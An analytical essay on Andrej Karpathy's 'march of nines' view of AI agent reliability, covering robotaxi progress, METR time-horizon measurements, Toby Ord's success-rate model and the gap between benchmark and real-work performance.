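Karpathy told Patel that Waymo got an early start by fitting its cars with many sensors, but that Tesla's approach was more scalable and the future would look more like it. So far, Tesla is well behind Waymo. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that progress had been slow and that the Austin fleet now appeared to be fully autonomous. By early November, Tesla offered rides without a safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology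 site IT之家.

The fleet is small but growing. In early September, Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas (Xinhua, *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin*, 2026). Of these, 45 were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, but this total may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

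Mileage alone doesn't show how many nines Tesla has reached. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in its data did not disclose their driverless mileage. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates. Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, so even a perfect record over 10 million miles would not be enough.

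## What the idea shows about AI agents and timelines

Karpathy told Patel that the march of nines was one reason he expected a "decade of agents" instead of the year of agents that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had declared. His remarks amount to an argument in four steps:

1. An agent can give an impressive demo with one nine of reliability or less.
2. Many jobs need several more nines before a company can leave them to an agent.
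3. Each nine takes the same large amount of work, and in self-driving a few nines took years.
4. Agents will therefore need something like a decade to do these jobs.

Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on experience and intuition, not on counting nines. When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said that he had watched about 15 years of AI predictions, that the remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

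Many of those problems were missing abilities. Karpathy judged agents against an employee or an intern, and he thought the agents of 2025 weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and lacked continual learning, the ability to remember what someone tells them and build on it later. Nines are a poor measure of a missing ability, because an agent that forgets its instructions overnight will always fail at a job that depends on them the next day, however reliable it is at each step. One invention might supply such an ability within a year, or developing it might take decades, and the history of self-driving is little help in predicting which.

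### Where failure is costly

Karpathy also limited the argument to tasks in which "the cost of failure is too high", and said that many jobs may not be like that. He included production software, because a mistake can open a security hole and expose the personal data of millions of people, but he excluded casual vibe coding.

With this condition, the argument no longer gives one date for all agents, because they can take over jobs where mistakes do little harm years before jobs where mistakes do serious harm. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Karpathy expected AI to take over perhaps 80% of the volume in jobs between these extremes and pass the other 20% to people, with call centres as a likely example. This requires an agent that can tell which cases to pass on, and the models in DMAIC-Bench would have been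 bad at that because they usually carried on when the data were unsound.

Software is also less uniform than Karpathy's comparison with driving suggests. A company can release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks, but a data leak, like a collision, can't be undone. An agent may therefore be ready to change the layout of a web page years before anyone should let it alter the login system unsupervised.

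### Patel's objections

Patel suggested several reasons why agents might spread faster than driverless cars. Much of the work on self-driving went into perception and the common sense needed to handle unfamiliar scenes, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. General models now come with both. Adapting one to a new profession might therefore be like taking a finished self-driving system to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

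Karpathy agreed that the models were more general but doubted how much this achieved without further work, since they were "still pretty fallible" and had many gaps. The perception failures reported in Humanity's First Exam (2026) give his view some support.

Another objection was that a robotaxi company has to buy a car for every additional driver, whereas an AI company only has to pay to run another copy of a model. Karpathy accepted this almost entirely. He said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", so he expected much faster adoption. He still expected delays from law, insurance and public opinion, and wondered what the office equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be. Running many copies can also be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers were using up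 to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

Patel also told Karpathy that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if its errors had to be that rare. He added, in support of Karpathy's point, that agents write code constantly, so they would get through seven years' worth of work in far less time.

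Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each working at a human pace and making one catastrophic mistake every seven years of work. Together they make about 143 such mistakes a year, or one every two and a half days. Easy copying speeds up adoption, but it also raises the number of nines of reliability that the whole fleet needs. The copies also share weaknesses, although a single correction can be applied to all of them.

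### How fast progress is

Mowshowitz thought a decade "seems like an eternity", though less so if Karpathy would count only something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agent. Karpathy defines AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

Their main disagreement was about speed. Karpathy expected improvements to arrive at roughly the same rate as in the past. Mowshowitz replied that investment was now huge and AI was already speeding up AI research, so the years from 2025 to 2035 could hardly resemble those from 2015 to 2025. He also rejected the idea that everything has to improve together. He argued that if engineers had kept one ingredient of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and modernised the rest, they would still have made a great deal of progress. His objection is only about how many months each extra nine of reliability takes,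 and doesn't affect Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work.

Events have supported Karpathy's view of self-driving. Mowshowitz described self-driving as growing exponentially before most people had noticed, and cited projections of about 500,000 Waymo rides a week by the end of 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Waymo was providing somewhat more than 500,000 a week.

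Sceptics have drawn a stronger conclusion from Karpathy's remarks, arguing that if AGI were close, AI would already have solved self-driving. That follows only if driving is easier than most other work, and by Karpathy's own condition it is unusually hard. A car has to act within a fraction of a second, nobody can check the action first, and a mistake may kill someone. AI could do a large share of office work before it could drive everywhere, so the history of self-driving is better evidence against confident forecasts than against AGI being close.

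Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those of people at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is making progress. Mowshowitz made a similar point, that even ten years is very little time to prepare for AGI.

### Karpathy's change of view

In the October interview, Karpathy was unimpressed by coding agents. He had just written nanochat, a minimal version of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines, and had found the models little help except for completing lines and writing routine code. They kept trying to replace a component he had built himself with the standard one they had learned from countless examples on the internet. He said the industry was exaggerating what such tools could do, and he called their output "slop".

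His opinion changed within months. In January 2026, he wrote that coding agents had crossed a threshold in December 2025. In a February post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited their higher quality and their new ability to persist with long tasks without losing track of them. In May, he joined Anthropic, which makes Claude, to speed up research with the model on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

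All of this is consistent with the line about any() and all(), because Karpathy attached "a number of asterisks" to his claim and "basically work" is a much lower standard than working every time. In February he proposed the name "agentic engineering" for professional work with agents, to distinguish it from vibe coding. The engineer directs the agents, reviews their work, and doesn't accept worse software in exchange for speed. The agents have much more autonomy than before, but it is still partial.

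Pretraining research also suits an unreliable agent better than most production software does. Researchers can test a change on a small model, measure whether it helped and discard it if it didn't, so the main loss from a failed attempt is computing time. The any() standard is often enough for this work, as long as the measurement is sound and someone checks the successes before they go into an expensive training run.

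Karpathy's change of view is harder to reconcile with the pace he expected. In October he said agents "just don't work" as employees and that fixing this would take about a decade. Two months later, they had become good enough to disrupt how he worked in the field he knew best.

The arithmetic of long tasks may explain why the December improvement felt so sudden. As the previous section showed, one more nine of reliability per step can turn an agent that mostly fails at 100-step tasks into one that mostly succeeds. Nobody has shown that the December models improved by exactly that much, but a march of nines is compatible with abrupt changes in usefulness. Such a sudden change fits less well with the idea that every nine takes years.

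### Time horizons

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it gives 80%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore the professionals' time, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

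METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By November 2026, public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate, which covered 2019 to 2024.

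The speed of progress surprised forecasters who knew the data well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had joined METR and thought her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had just scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

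The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the measure of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in an agent's ability can also move its 80% horizon a long way if that horizon lies in the 2-to-30-minute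 range, as GPT-5's did.

### From 50% to 99%

A 50% horizon is far from what most customers mean by a product. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for converting it to higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, and that any failure ruins the task. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task, then:

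chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. An agent that completes half of 27-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

METR's measurements suggest that the model overestimates 80% horizons. It predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25. For OpenAI's earlier o3, which has a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, it predicts 30 minutes, but METR measured 20.

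The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The simplest form of Ord's model would give all of these tasks similar odds of success. Some short tasks are hard for an agent, which lowers the task length at which its average success rate is 80%. A company that knows which tasks the agent completes reliably may still be able to use it for them, though six runs per task are too few to be sure which those are.

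METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. Extending a METR-style curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, while Ord's model gives two minutes. The gap between these estimates shows that the existing data contain little information about high reliability.

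### What fast doubling changes

METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, the ratios between these horizons stay fixed, and the doubling time determines how long it takes to reach a given level of reliability. The table uses Ord's model to show how long it would take to get from the first agent that completes a task half the time to successors that complete it at higher rates.

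| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 34 months |

Once failures are rare, each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate on a task of fixed length. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the old rate and 12 months at the new one. Karpathy recalls that each nine took 20 to 30 months at Tesla. So even if every nine takes the same amount of work, agents may now be gaining nines about twice as fast as Tesla did.

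Faster doubling doesn't close the gap between demo and product, because developers also move on to longer tasks. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, Ord's model gives a 97.5% success rate on one-hour tasks, and 99.9% would follow in about 17 months. By then, however, developers would be demonstrating agents on tasks of several hundred hours, and the agents would fail about half the time. Someone who wants an agent for one particular job can wait for it to become reliable, but agents will remain unreliable at the most impressive tasks they can do.

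### Real work

These waits apply to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score. Karpathy disliked the METR chart as a measure of progress, and his objection is reasonable if the aim is to replace an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, but Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

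In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", less than a year after Karpathy had suggested that an AI intern was a decade away. OpenAI defines an intern more narrowly than he did. Its intern carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work, set the priorities and judge the results.

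The figures behind the announcement are less impressive than the title. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed needed human intervention. An AI intern that can sometimes finish several days' work but fails at half of its shorter tasks meets Karpathy's any() standard for a demo but is far from meeting the all() standard for a product.

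The gap is even wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models derived from benchmark scores and METR's trend. The estimates were 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam's figures imply that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

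METR's latest result is consistent with a gap of that size. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%, which is 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the assignments. Employees sometimes ask for things that are impossible or that they haven't explained properly, and failing at those doesn't show how long a task an agent can handle.

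Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This covers only four months at one company, but if the difference persists, the waits in the table are too short for the work Karpathy had in mind, and agents' progress on tests will continue to outpace growth in the work employers can leave to them.
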